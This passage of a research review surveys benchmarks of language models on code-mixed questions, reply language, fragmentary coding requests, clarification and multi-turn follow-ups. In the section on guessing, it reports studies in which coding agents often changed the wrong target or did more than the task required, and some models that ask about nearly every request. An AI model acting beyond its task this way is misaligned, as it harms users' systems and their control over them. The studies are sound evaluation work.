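Scores fall steadily as the question becomes less English, as expected if the models know the other language poorly. If mixing were the main problem, both mixed versions would score below both single-language versions. In three of the ten models, all from the Qwen family, the mixed version with the other language's grammar did score lowest, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. However, a larger Qwen model had translated the questions, and its wording may have suited these three models.

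The version with English grammar also contains more English, 59% of its tokens compared with 40%. To see whether grammar matters separately, Park and colleagues measured how similar a model's internal vector for a mixed question was to its vector for the English version, then subtracted the similarity to the version in the other language. The result averaged +0.25 with English grammar and −0.32 with the other language's grammar. In the two models for which they report a further check, a clear gap between the two grammars remained among questions with similar shares of English. So grammar affects how a model represents a question. The check didn't cover the accuracy of the answers, which may still depend mostly on how much English a question contains.

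Khullar and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of how unfamiliar script affects models. They had GPT-4o translate 453 health prompts into six languages, each in both native script and Roman letters. Five models then judged how urgent each prompt was, and they scored 5.4 points lower on average with Roman letters. On real user messages, Qwen3-80B scored 70.5 when users had written in Roman letters and 78.2 when they had written in native script. After GPT-4o converted the romanized messages to native script, Qwen3-80B's score on them rose to 78.0.

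CodeMixQA shows no such consistent effect. On its Bengali–English questions, romanizing the Bengali lowered the smaller open OpenAI model's score from 17.7 to 11.8 but raised Llama 70B's from 15.8 to 17.4. Those questions already contain a lot of English, which may make the script of the remaining words matter less. Sharing an alphabet with English doesn't prevent losses. On a wider set of embedding tasks, the English model e5-large-v2 lost 11 to 12 points when Zeng and colleagues mixed English with Spanish or German, and nearly 13 when they mixed it with Japanese.

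Unnatural sentences exaggerate the losses in some tests but not in others. Mohamed and colleagues found that replacing about 20% of words at random caused about the same loss as their noun replacements, which follow grammatical rules. Random and natural switches also gave almost equal scores in CodeMixQA. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026), which mixes other languages into Romanian text, random insertion lowered some models' results by over 10% compared with grammar-based mixing, while GPT-5 mini's results varied by at most 5% between methods. The losses on hand-written search queries show that mixing can lower results without machine-made sentences, but those queries are rewrites of English ones, not messages that bilingual users typed spontaneously.

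### Does the model answer in the right language?

An accurate reply can still be in the wrong language, and scores for factual answers can miss this error. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) examined 335 real ChatGPT conversations that mixed Korean and English. Users specified the reply language in only 45 of them, about 13%, and expected the model to work it out in the rest.

People mostly agree that when a sentence mixes languages, the reply should be in the matrix language, the one that supplies the sentence's grammar. If someone pastes in an English passage and asks in Korean what it means, the answer should be in Korean. If they ask in Korean for the passage to be edited, the result should be in English. Native speakers who checked the test prompts said that for more than 90% of the prompts, a reply in the wrong language would at least make them state the language next time.

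Models often replied in the wrong language when they should have replied in English. On English sentences with Korean nouns, GPT-5.1 replied in English only 24% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 22%, while the older Qwen 2.5 did so 75% of the time. With Chinese nouns, GPT-5.1's rate was 9%. On Korean sentences with English nouns, the models replied in Korean more than 99% of the time.

All five models did almost perfectly when the prompt named the reply language, so they can write in the right language but often choose the wrong one. Asking them to decide on a language before answering often made the results worse. More than 92% of replies were in the language the model had chosen, so most of the errors came from choosing the wrong language.

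The choice of reply language seems to depend partly on superficial cues. The more Korean letters an English sentence contained, the more likely the reply was to be in Korean. A Korean reply was also more likely when the last word was Korean, as in "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?", an English question about warm-up sets that ends with the Korean word for exercise.

Das and colleagues found the opposite bias with romanized Indian languages. Their prompts asked the models to reply in the language and script of the input. Claude Opus 4.6 still reverted to English in 36% of its replies, Llama 3.1 8B in nearly all of them, and Sarvam-30B, a model trained for Indian languages, in 26%. These rates may be too high because the measure seems to mistake some romanized text for English. Two models that the researchers had retrained on mixed text scored 99.9% on it, which the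 researchers attributed to the Roman script of the replies.

Roman letters may also push models towards English, just as Korean letters push them towards Korean. But the alphabet can't fully explain the bias against English, because Oh and colleagues also found it with Indonesian, which uses the same alphabet.

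## What is lost when a request is only a fragment?

Coding agents solve about 6 percentage points fewer tasks when they get the kind of short request developers type instead of a full report. Casual wording does little harm by itself. For bug fixes, most of the loss comes from leaving out the expected behavior, which an agent often can't work out from the code. The agent could ask the user for it, but some models almost never do.

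### What developers leave out

Coding provides the best evidence about fragments because automatic tests can check the result however the request was worded. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and changing code. Researchers often test these agents on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from problems reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The agent gets the written report and the project's code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes a set of tests.

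Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared 1,229 of these reports with 718 requests from the *SWE-chat* logs. They took only the first request of each session and discarded more than half of the candidates, mostly because an agent or another tool had written the text. GPT-5.4 then sorted the contents of each bug report into five categories:

- the problem, such as "Server crashes on empty input"
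- the desired behavior, meaning what should happen instead
- steps for reproducing the failure
- the environment, such as software versions
- additional information, such as links and dates

Requests for new features have three categories: the feature itself, the motivation for it, and additional information.

Developers stated only the problem or feature, sometimes with additional information, in 88% of the real requests and 7% of the benchmark reports. The table shows how often the other categories appeared.

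| Category | Real requests | Benchmark reports |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behavior (bug fixes) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Reproduction steps (bug fixes) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment (bug fixes) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (features) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The style also differed, with 87% of real requests written casually and 94% of benchmark reports written formally. These figures describe only what an agent has when it starts work, since developers can add details later in a session.

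### The same tasks with shorter requests

To measure the effect on performance, Kim and colleagues built 381 sets of matched prompts, 192 for bug fixes and 189 for features. They split each original report into the categories above, so that they could leave out any of them, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the text as casual, confident commands. Code, error messages and file paths stayed the same. One complete request was "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command."

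The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with the original reports and with requests that match the real ones in style and content. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Model | Original report | Realistic request | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | 8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | 5.1 |
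| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | 5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | 4.0 |

The average drop is 6.4 points, with a drop of 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for features. Six of the seven models also cost slightly more per task with the shorter requests, probably because they searched longer for the missing information.

The ranking also changes. MiMo V2.5 Pro rises from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. This is weak evidence that MiMo is the better choice for real requests, since its lead is only half a point. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift between the two models, but they singled out this pair from 21. Their test also counts a task as solved only if at least two of the three runs succeeded, which puts the shift at 3.7 points, compared with 1.5 in the averages above.

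Kim and colleagues tested none of the strongest models of 2026, and they name GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as missing. Such models might infer more from the code, but among the seven tested, the better models didn't keep more of their original score. All seven lost between 10% and 16% of it.

### Which missing details matter

Four of the models also received bug reports with one category after another removed. The table shows the percentage of bugs they fixed.

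| Contents of the report | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiMo V2.5 Pro | MiMo V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, original wording | 59.4 | 56.2 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
| Everything, casual wording | 57.8 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| Additional information removed | 55.9 | 57.1 | 53.3 | 51.6 |
| Environment also removed | 56.6 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Reproduction steps also removed | 56.6 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 52.8 |
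| Desired behavior also removed | 48.1 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 45.7 |

The first two rows contain the same information, so the difference between them is the effect of style. On average, casual wording made no difference for bug fixes and lowered completion by 1.8 points for features, and none of the eight comparisons is significant. A small effect is still possible, since MiMo V2.5's completion rate for feature requests was 3.9 points lower with casual wording. The rewriting changed tone and sentence type but not spelling, so these results don't show how coding agents handle typos.

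*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2026) also turns benchmark reports into user-style requests, based on patterns in real developer interactions. But according to Kim and colleagues, its rewrites change several properties at once, so a drop in performance could come from the wording, the missing details or both.

Removing the desired behavior lowered the success rate by 7.1 to 8.9 points, while removing the three categories before it lowered the rate by 1.8 points in total. For features, leaving out the motivation lowered the rate by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was clear for only one of the four models.

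Reproduction steps probably add so little because an agent can often work them out by running the code and triggering the crash itself. It can also look up software versions on the machine it is using. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that better programming models recover missing details by reproducing errors themselves. The order in which details were removed doesn't explain the result, because Kim and colleagues' additional comparisons imply that adding reproduction steps to a bare problem statement changed the two DeepSeek models' success rates by only −0.2 and +2.3 points. These are averages, so a bug that appears only under unusual conditions may still be impossible to find without the steps.

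Running the code can show that a server crashes on empty input, but not what it should do instead. The server could return an empty result, show an error message or ignore the request, and each would stop the crash. If the user doesn't say which behavior they want and the tests accept only one, an agent can make a reasonable repair and still fail, just as a program can sort a matrix in the wrong direction because nobody stated the order.

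The tests may also exaggerate how much it matters to describe the desired behavior. Tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the harder of the two source benchmarks, come with a list of requirements describing the behavior the tests check. Kim and colleagues treated this list as part of the report, so removing the desired behavior probably removed much of the list too. A real user might have accepted some of the repairs that failed the tests.

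Full benchmark prompts can have the same problem. DeepSWE is a benchmark whose prompts people wrote from scratch, and *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of its 113 prompts as underspecified. In two of these tasks, all the programs passed the official tests but failed an extra test based on the reference solution. Each prompt allowed two readings, and the programs followed a different one from the reference solution.

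*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) ranks the missing details in a different order. Hiding one to three categories of information from SWE-bench reports cut one open model's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error information, such as an error message or a record of where the code crashed, was most strongly associated with success, and expected behavior mattered less. The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. The results are still compatible with *RealSWE*, which always keeps the description of the failure, because an agent needs information about what is going wrong before it can use a description of what should happen.

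### Guessing, inspecting or asking

An agent that receives "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" can guess the desired behavior, look for clues in the code, or ask. Looking first makes sense, because similar functions in the same project may all handle empty input the same way. If they don't, whether to guess or ask depends on how hard a mistake would be to undo. The agent can guess at an error message, which is easy to correct later, but it should ask which database to delete, because that mistake may be permanent.

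Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on 69 kinds of routine maintenance, such as deleting old files and undoing software releases. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action and the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared system. A vague instruction might refer to "the old one" when several things fit. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted.

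Unclear targets caused most of the wrong-target errors, and the agents were hardly more cautious when there were signs that a mistake would be serious. The error rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers deliberately made most of the instructions vague or risky and let the agents act without approval.

A vague detail can be worse than a missing one. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail sometimes made the gap easier to notice.

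An agent may also have to start work before it can recognise a gap. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five details in each of 300 coding and database tasks. One task requires the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races but doesn't define "quick". When Claude Opus 4.6 could explore the database, its questions covered 61% of the gaps. With only the written request, they covered 11%. Agents required to ask all their questions before starting would therefore miss many of the gaps.

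### How often agents ask

*Ambig-SWE* gave agents either a full SWE-bench report or a short summary of one, and recorded whether the agents asked a question in the first three turns. It tested a neutral instruction, that agents could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one, that asking was critical to success. Ideally, an agent would always ask about the summaries and never about the full reports.

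| Model | Summaries with no question, neutral | Full reports with a question, neutral | Summaries with no question, strong | Full reports with a question, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The stronger instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling which requests needed clarification, but it mostly made Llama ask about everything. Qwen 3 Coder never asked for clarification.

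Later models also differ widely in how often they ask the user questions, and the setup of the test strongly affects the rates. Pu and colleagues gave agents incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used a selection of the same tasks and reported rates of 52%, 23% and zero. The models ranked in the same order in both tests.

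In real use, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Of the times it stopped on its own, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. Claude itself labeled the half a million turns behind these figures. They don't show how often Claude Code should have asked but didn't.

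### Whether asking helps

Agents usually do better when they ask, though seldom as well as with a complete request. When *Ambig-SWE* required agents to ask about the summaries, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of what it was with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 54%. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the language model playing the user knew which files needed changing, and many real users wouldn't.

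King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, gave agents a vague request for each of 500 coding tasks and let them get the details through conversation. Averaged over four models, a standard agent that rarely asked for information solved 32.9% of the tasks, and a version designed to ask solved 44.1%. The second version also cost less, at $0.40 per task compared with $0.48. GPT-5 mini did about as well as the larger GPT-5, which sometimes asked unnecessary questions or failed to follow up on a missing detail.

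Results are much worse when a task has several gaps and the agent must resolve all of them. In *HiL-Bench*, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds:

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Coding tasks, full information | Coding tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
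| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it has only a 14% chance of resolving all the gaps in a request with four (0.61⁴). The benchmark includes only tasks that models almost never solve by guessing. It therefore measures how well agents recognise when they need help, not how much performance drops when a request is an ordinary fragment.

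The timing of an answer matters too. Gulati and colleagues gave agents the missing information at fixed points in their work, whether or not they had asked for it. In tasks that used outside tools, agents that never learned the goal succeeded 40% of the time. Learning the goal 10% of the way through raised this to 78%, but learning it 30% of the way through raised it only to 50%, and by 70% it no longer helped. Information about which data to use kept some of its value until about halfway. Each group had only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model. In a separate test where agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 first asked after 43% of its actions on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 50%, which would usually be too late for a missing goal.

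### Fragments outside coding

Missing details also hurt agents that do other kinds of work. Pu and colleagues removed one or two details from each of 100 tasks that required outside tools and data. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all of the complete versions, but it solved only 47% of the incomplete ones without asking questions and 78% when it could ask. The researchers chose half of the incomplete versions because agents had consistently failed them in trials, so the drop to 47% is larger than it would be if details had been removed at random.

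As in coding, success depended on the type of detail that was missing. Opus solved 37% of the tasks that lacked a constraint, such as what counts as a "top" customer, but 92% of those that lacked background knowledge. On office tasks in a simulated software company, being able to ask questions raised the success rates of five models by only 4 to 7 points.

None of these experiments covers a short everyday question such as "rice in fridge how long". A chatbot can answer both readings of that question by giving the time for cooked rice and adding a sentence about dry rice. An agent that has to change a file or send an email usually has to pick one reading.

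### What questions cost the user

Each question interrupts someone, so researchers also measure how well agents choose what to ask. Trinh and colleagues use precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves. They combine the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 had the best score, 57.5%, and just over half of its questions were relevant.

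Users are also unlikely to know the answers to many questions. Someone who reports a bug can share an error message but may not know the order in which the program's internal components run. In *Asking What Matters*, GPT-5 asked roughly five questions per task, and only about 37% of them requested information that was in the full report but missing from the short one. Its questions raised the coding agent's success rate from 22.4% to 35.6%. A small model trained to choose its questions did about as well with three per task.

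Agents ask fewer questions when told the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was present and waiting to answer, or that the user was very busy and it should ask only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, the number of questions fell by more than half, from 266 to 124. The gain from asking, measured by the share of intermediate goals the agent met, fell by about a third, from 25.6 to 16.7 points.

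These experiments count questions but don't measure how much time or patience answering them takes, because language models simulated the users. Real people may reply hours later, misunderstand the question or give up on the agent.

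## Why do follow-ups without context go wrong?

When a follow-up depends on something said earlier, the model usually has the information it needs but may have already committed to an answer based on guesses. If the follow-up depends on something the model has never seen, the model should look that up or ask, but many models answer anyway.

### Two kinds of missing context

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot what the red jacket costs in a medium. The bot says $80, and the customer writes "and for the blue one?" The earlier messages show that the customer wants the price of the blue jacket in a medium.

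Another customer opens a new chat and writes "Same as last time, please." If the shop's system stores past orders, the bot can check them. If not, the bot has no way to know what the customer ordered and should ask. In WaLLM's traffic, about a third of the queries that needed outside context were of this second kind.

### Splitting a task across messages

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested the first kind by splitting the information in complete benchmark tasks across several messages. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The split version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add the hourly rate, the target and the melting. If a model answers before the melting is mentioned, it will get 3 hours and later have to replace that with the correct answer,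 5 hours.

A user simulator, a language model told to play the user, has all the pieces. At each turn it picks the one that best fits the conversation, rewords it and sends it. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. Whenever it proposes a full answer, a program marks it, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. The model therefore gets several chances, which makes the test fairly lenient.

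The experiment used 600 tasks of six types: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school math, captions for tables, and summaries of long document collections. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in three forms: the original request, the split version, and a single message listing all the pieces.

The drop in accuracy is larger in Laban and Hayashi's detailed scores than in their summary, which gives a fall from about 90% to 65%. Across the 15 models and the four types of task with right-or-wrong answers, accuracy averaged 84% with the original request and 49% with the split version. Across all six types, the relative drop averaged 39%. When the pieces were listed in one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so lost information and new wording can explain little of the drop.

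Two messages were enough to cause the problem in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But both models translated a German document about as well when the simulator sent it two sentences at a time as when it sent the whole text, because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one. The problem seems to come from messages that change an answer the model has already started to build.

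### Lower ability or lower reliability

To see whether models lose ability or consistency, Laban and Hayashi calculate three measures for each task from its N scores, S₁ to S_N, which range from 0 to 100:

- average performance = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is how well the model does in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between good and bad runs. Splitting the tasks lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same split task differed by about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models mainly become less reliable.

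That conclusion depends partly on the measures. On a right-or-wrong task, every run scores 0 or 100. A model that succeeds in all ten runs has an average of 100, an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in only four, its average falls to 40 and its unreliability rises to 100, but its aptitude stays at 100. Aptitude falls only if the model fails at least nine of the ten runs. The small loss of aptitude therefore means models could still solve most of these tasks some of the time.

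Making the models' word choice less random didn't solve the problem. At the least random setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on complete requests but stayed at around 30 in split conversations, where a small difference in an early reply can change everything that follows.

Laban and Hayashi trace the failures to models answering too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then building on their earlier wrong answers. The models also give too much weight to the first and last messages. Performance fell about as much for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as for the others. The reasoning models' replies were a third longer, which gave them more chances to make assumptions.

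### Results for newer models

All 15 of those models date from 2025 or earlier. Chen, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), using 414 of the same tasks and eight models, several of them from 2026. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% when the task came in a single message to 55.4% when it was split across several. Only the last reply counted, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by four of the newer models, with the single-message score first.

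| Model | Code | Math | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 97 → 73 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |

The newer models have nearly closed the gap in code, but not elsewhere. On split database tasks, they do about as well as the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which scored 38%. Training can close most of the gap, so the information the models need is available to them. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models taught themselves to handle split tasks. This recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance and raised one model's database score from 38.5% to 82.2%.

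Even in code, the newer models' scores can drop sharply. When the simulated user asked two clarifying questions that didn't change the task, Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 88% to 58% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 99% to 68%.

Accuracy also fell when users changed their minds. In one example, a user who wants four bags suggests two and then decides against it. Across the eight models, rejected suggestions like this lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 47.4%, although the task was unchanged. Accepted changes lowered it to 49.9%. In about 60% of the new errors after a rejection, the final reply contained the rejected detail. Chen and colleagues infer that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in effect. The problem also occurs outside conversations, since adding a suggestion and its rejection to a single complete message lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%.

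Spreading instructions over several turns doesn't always make results worse. *FronTalk* (2026) tests how well models build websites through conversation, with detailed, explicit instructions at every turn. GPT-4o did better this way than with all the instructions in one message, while Qwen3-Coder-480B did worse.

### Removing the model's own replies

If models build on their early mistakes, hiding those mistakes from them should help. Huang and colleagues tested this on the split math problems by keeping the user's messages and replacing each earlier reply with a short placeholder. Accuracy partly recovered. In some of the problems this fixed, the model had originally invented a detail early on and carried it through to the final answer.

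The same thing happens in real conversations. One user asked for code that grouped data with UMAP, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead." The model carried over a setting that belonged to UMAP, which introduced a bug. When its earlier reply was removed from the conversation, it wrote correct code. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 14.3% of 729 GPT-5.2 replies in WildChat conversations as having this kind of carry-over.

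When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the error disappeared in every case they retested. They take this as evidence that the content of the replies causes the problem, not the length of the conversation. The result was partly guaranteed, though, since a model can't carry over an error from a reply that is no longer in its context.

Deleting the model's earlier replies can also remove context that a follow-up needs. After asking for references, a user may write "The second one is not working", which makes no sense without the model's list. On real conversations, removing all earlier replies modestly lowered the judged quality of the answers. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary worked better than removing it, and often better than keeping the full text.

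### Searching documents during a conversation

A chatbot that searches documents before answering also has to turn the follow-up into a search query. If it searches for "and for the blue one?", it may find pages about anything blue. If it uses the whole conversation as the query, the results may match old details rather than the new one.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *LOST IN CONVERSATION OR LOST IN TRANSLATION?*, compared these two choices. They took 750 questions that each require several facts and split them into clues, such as "it was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". Ten models answered using seven search methods. The table shows how closely their answers matched the reference answers, out of 100.

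| Search method | Complete question | Split, all user messages searched | Split, last message searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 40.7 |
| Dense embeddings | 45.4 | 39.4 | 36.2 |
| BM25 | 36.5 | 30.0 | 32.9 |
| Average of all seven | 43.6 | 38.5 | 36.5 |

Searching with all the user's messages lowered the score by 11.7% on average, and searching with only the last one lowered it by 16.3%. BM25, however, did better with only the last message, perhaps because it matches words and those from earlier clues outweighed those from the new one.

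Part of the loss comes from rewording the question, even without a multi-turn conversation. When Handa and Azad put all the clues in one message, BM25 found 18.6% of the passages needed to answer, compared with 45.6% for the original question. Methods that first use a language model to pick out names and keywords were much less sensitive to the rewording.

Last-message queries led to worse answers even though the searches in a conversation together found 61% of the needed passages, compared with 57% for the complete question. Handa and Azad attribute this to models failing to combine evidence from different turns. The design probably contributes, since the model receives only the newest passages at each turn. It loses the earlier ones unless its replies mention them, so deleting those replies could do more harm in a system like this than in an ordinary chat.

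Models differed widely in how many points they lost in conversation when the search used all the messages. GPT-5.6 Luna had the best scores but lost 5.4 points, while Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7.

### Coding with gradual instructions

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations during long programming jobs. It takes 75 demanding tasks from three coding benchmarks and gives the full requirements to a user simulator modeled on the terse, exacting developers in the *SWE-chat* logs. The simulator opens with a vague request, inspects the agent's code and adds requirements one at a time. The benchmarks' original tests then check the final code.

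| Model | Full request | Gradual instructions | Cost per task, full | Cost per task, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 | $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 | $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 | $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | $2.96 | $6.10 |

The two best models lost about half their score and cost two to three and a half times as much. The full requests ran only once, so small differences such as Sonnet's 2.6 points could be chance, but the top two models' drops are too large to be chance.

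These sessions combine a sparse first request with gradual follow-ups, but the agents eventually received nearly all the requirements. By the end, the code from GPT-5.5 and both Claude models addressed more than 90% of the requirements on average, as judged by another model. In the failed sessions, about a third of the recorded problems were requirements the agent had received but never implemented, and another third were ordinary bugs. About 12% were requirements the simulator had never provided, which is a fault of the test.

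The simulated user's manner also matters. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks with the exacting developer and 29.3% with a plainer simulator that gave most of the requirements at once. Both results are far below the 50.7% it solved with a full request.

### Clear and unclear references

Many follow-ups depend on a pronoun or a phrase such as "the other one". A good reader works out what it refers to when the context makes that clear, and notices when the context doesn't. Models have trouble doing both.

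*CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,930 sentences. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", readers take "he" to be Matthew. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", "she" could be either woman. The table shows how often models resolved the clear pronouns and noticed the unclear ones under different instructions.

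| Reader and instruction | Clear pronouns resolved | Unclear pronouns noticed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, question only | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to reason about ambiguity step by step | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o, question only | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, told it may answer "ambiguous" | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o, told to wait and check the context | 5.2% | 99.6% |
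| o3, told it may answer "ambiguous" | 41.6% | 73.2% |

Instructions that made a model notice more unclear pronouns also made it reject clear ones. Similarly, in *Ambig-SWE*, telling Llama 3.1 70B that asking questions was critical made it ask about nearly every coding request.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair because the answer options differed. People could answer "probably Matthew", which counted as correct on clear sentences and as noticing the ambiguity on unclear ones. A person who always answered "probably" with the likelier name could have done well on both. The models usually had to choose between a name and "ambiguous".

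Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, put unclear references into short conversations. In one example, the conversation mentions a helicopter and a drum, then the user asks "Why can it fly?" Common sense suggests that "it" means the helicopter. If the conversation also mentions an owl, "it" could mean either the helicopter or the owl. A reply to this second version counted as correct if it covered both, expressed uncertainty or asked which one the user meant.

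All five models handled at least 90% of the clear cases acceptably. When a question had two possible readings, GPT-4o replied correctly to 81% of the English questions, while GPT-4o mini stayed below 13% in every language. When the user also requested simple language, the models almost never asked for clarification or hedged, and the share of correct replies fell sharply. People who need simple language, such as learners and children, may therefore be more likely to get a confident answer that misreads their question.

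Further training raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct replies to unclear questions from 13% to 96%. Most of the new replies were requests for clarification. The retrained model was tested only on unclear questions, so the results don't show whether it had also begun to ask for clarification of clear ones, as GPT-4o did in the pronoun test.

It is also uncertain how often a model should ask for clarification. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one person told another what to build in the game Minecraft. The builders hardly ever asked about an unclear reference. Instead, they guessed, built something and then asked "like that?" Guessing sometimes led to extra work. One builder, told to do "the same thing on the other side", guessed and later had to rebuild a lot. A language model given the same conversation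 first asked whether the blocks should be mirrored.

None of these tests includes a reference to an earlier session, such as "same as last time". The models tended to answer unclear questions, which suggests that they would often guess here too. However, that evidence comes from older models and from cases where the possible answers were available to them.

### Rewriting the follow-up

A common remedy is to have a language model turn each follow-up into a standalone question before the system searches or answers. For example, "And for the blue one?" becomes "What does the blue jacket cost in a medium?" The model has to identify what "one" refers to and keep only the details that still apply.

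Each step can go wrong. If the customer had asked about a jacket and a scarf, the rewriter might choose the scarf, and the answering model would receive a clear question with no sign that the rewriter had guessed. The rewriter might lose "in a medium", or keep a size the customer had since rejected, the kind of mistake Chen and colleagues found. It can't recover the customer's last order from a new chat, so it has to leave the gap or invent something. Many later messages are already complete, and rewriting them only adds a chance of error. Even a faithful rewrite can change what a search finds, as the BM25 results show.

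A recap is simpler because it repeats the user's earlier messages without interpreting them. Laban and Hayashi tried a single recap at the end of the conversation and a running one that repeated all of them at each turn. The table shows average accuracy on the four right-or-wrong task types.

| Form of the request | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
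| Split | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Split, with a running recap | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| Split, with a recap at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The final recap contains the same facts as the single message, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with it. The only major difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers. Starting a new chat with all the facts in one message should therefore work better than repeating them in the old one. Recaps can work better in document search, where Handa and Azad found that they could fully restore performance for the methods that pick out names and keywords first.

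A recap at the end is also impractical in a real conversation, because the system can't predict which message will be the last. The running recap avoids that problem, but it recovered only 6 of the 34 points that GPT-4o had lost.

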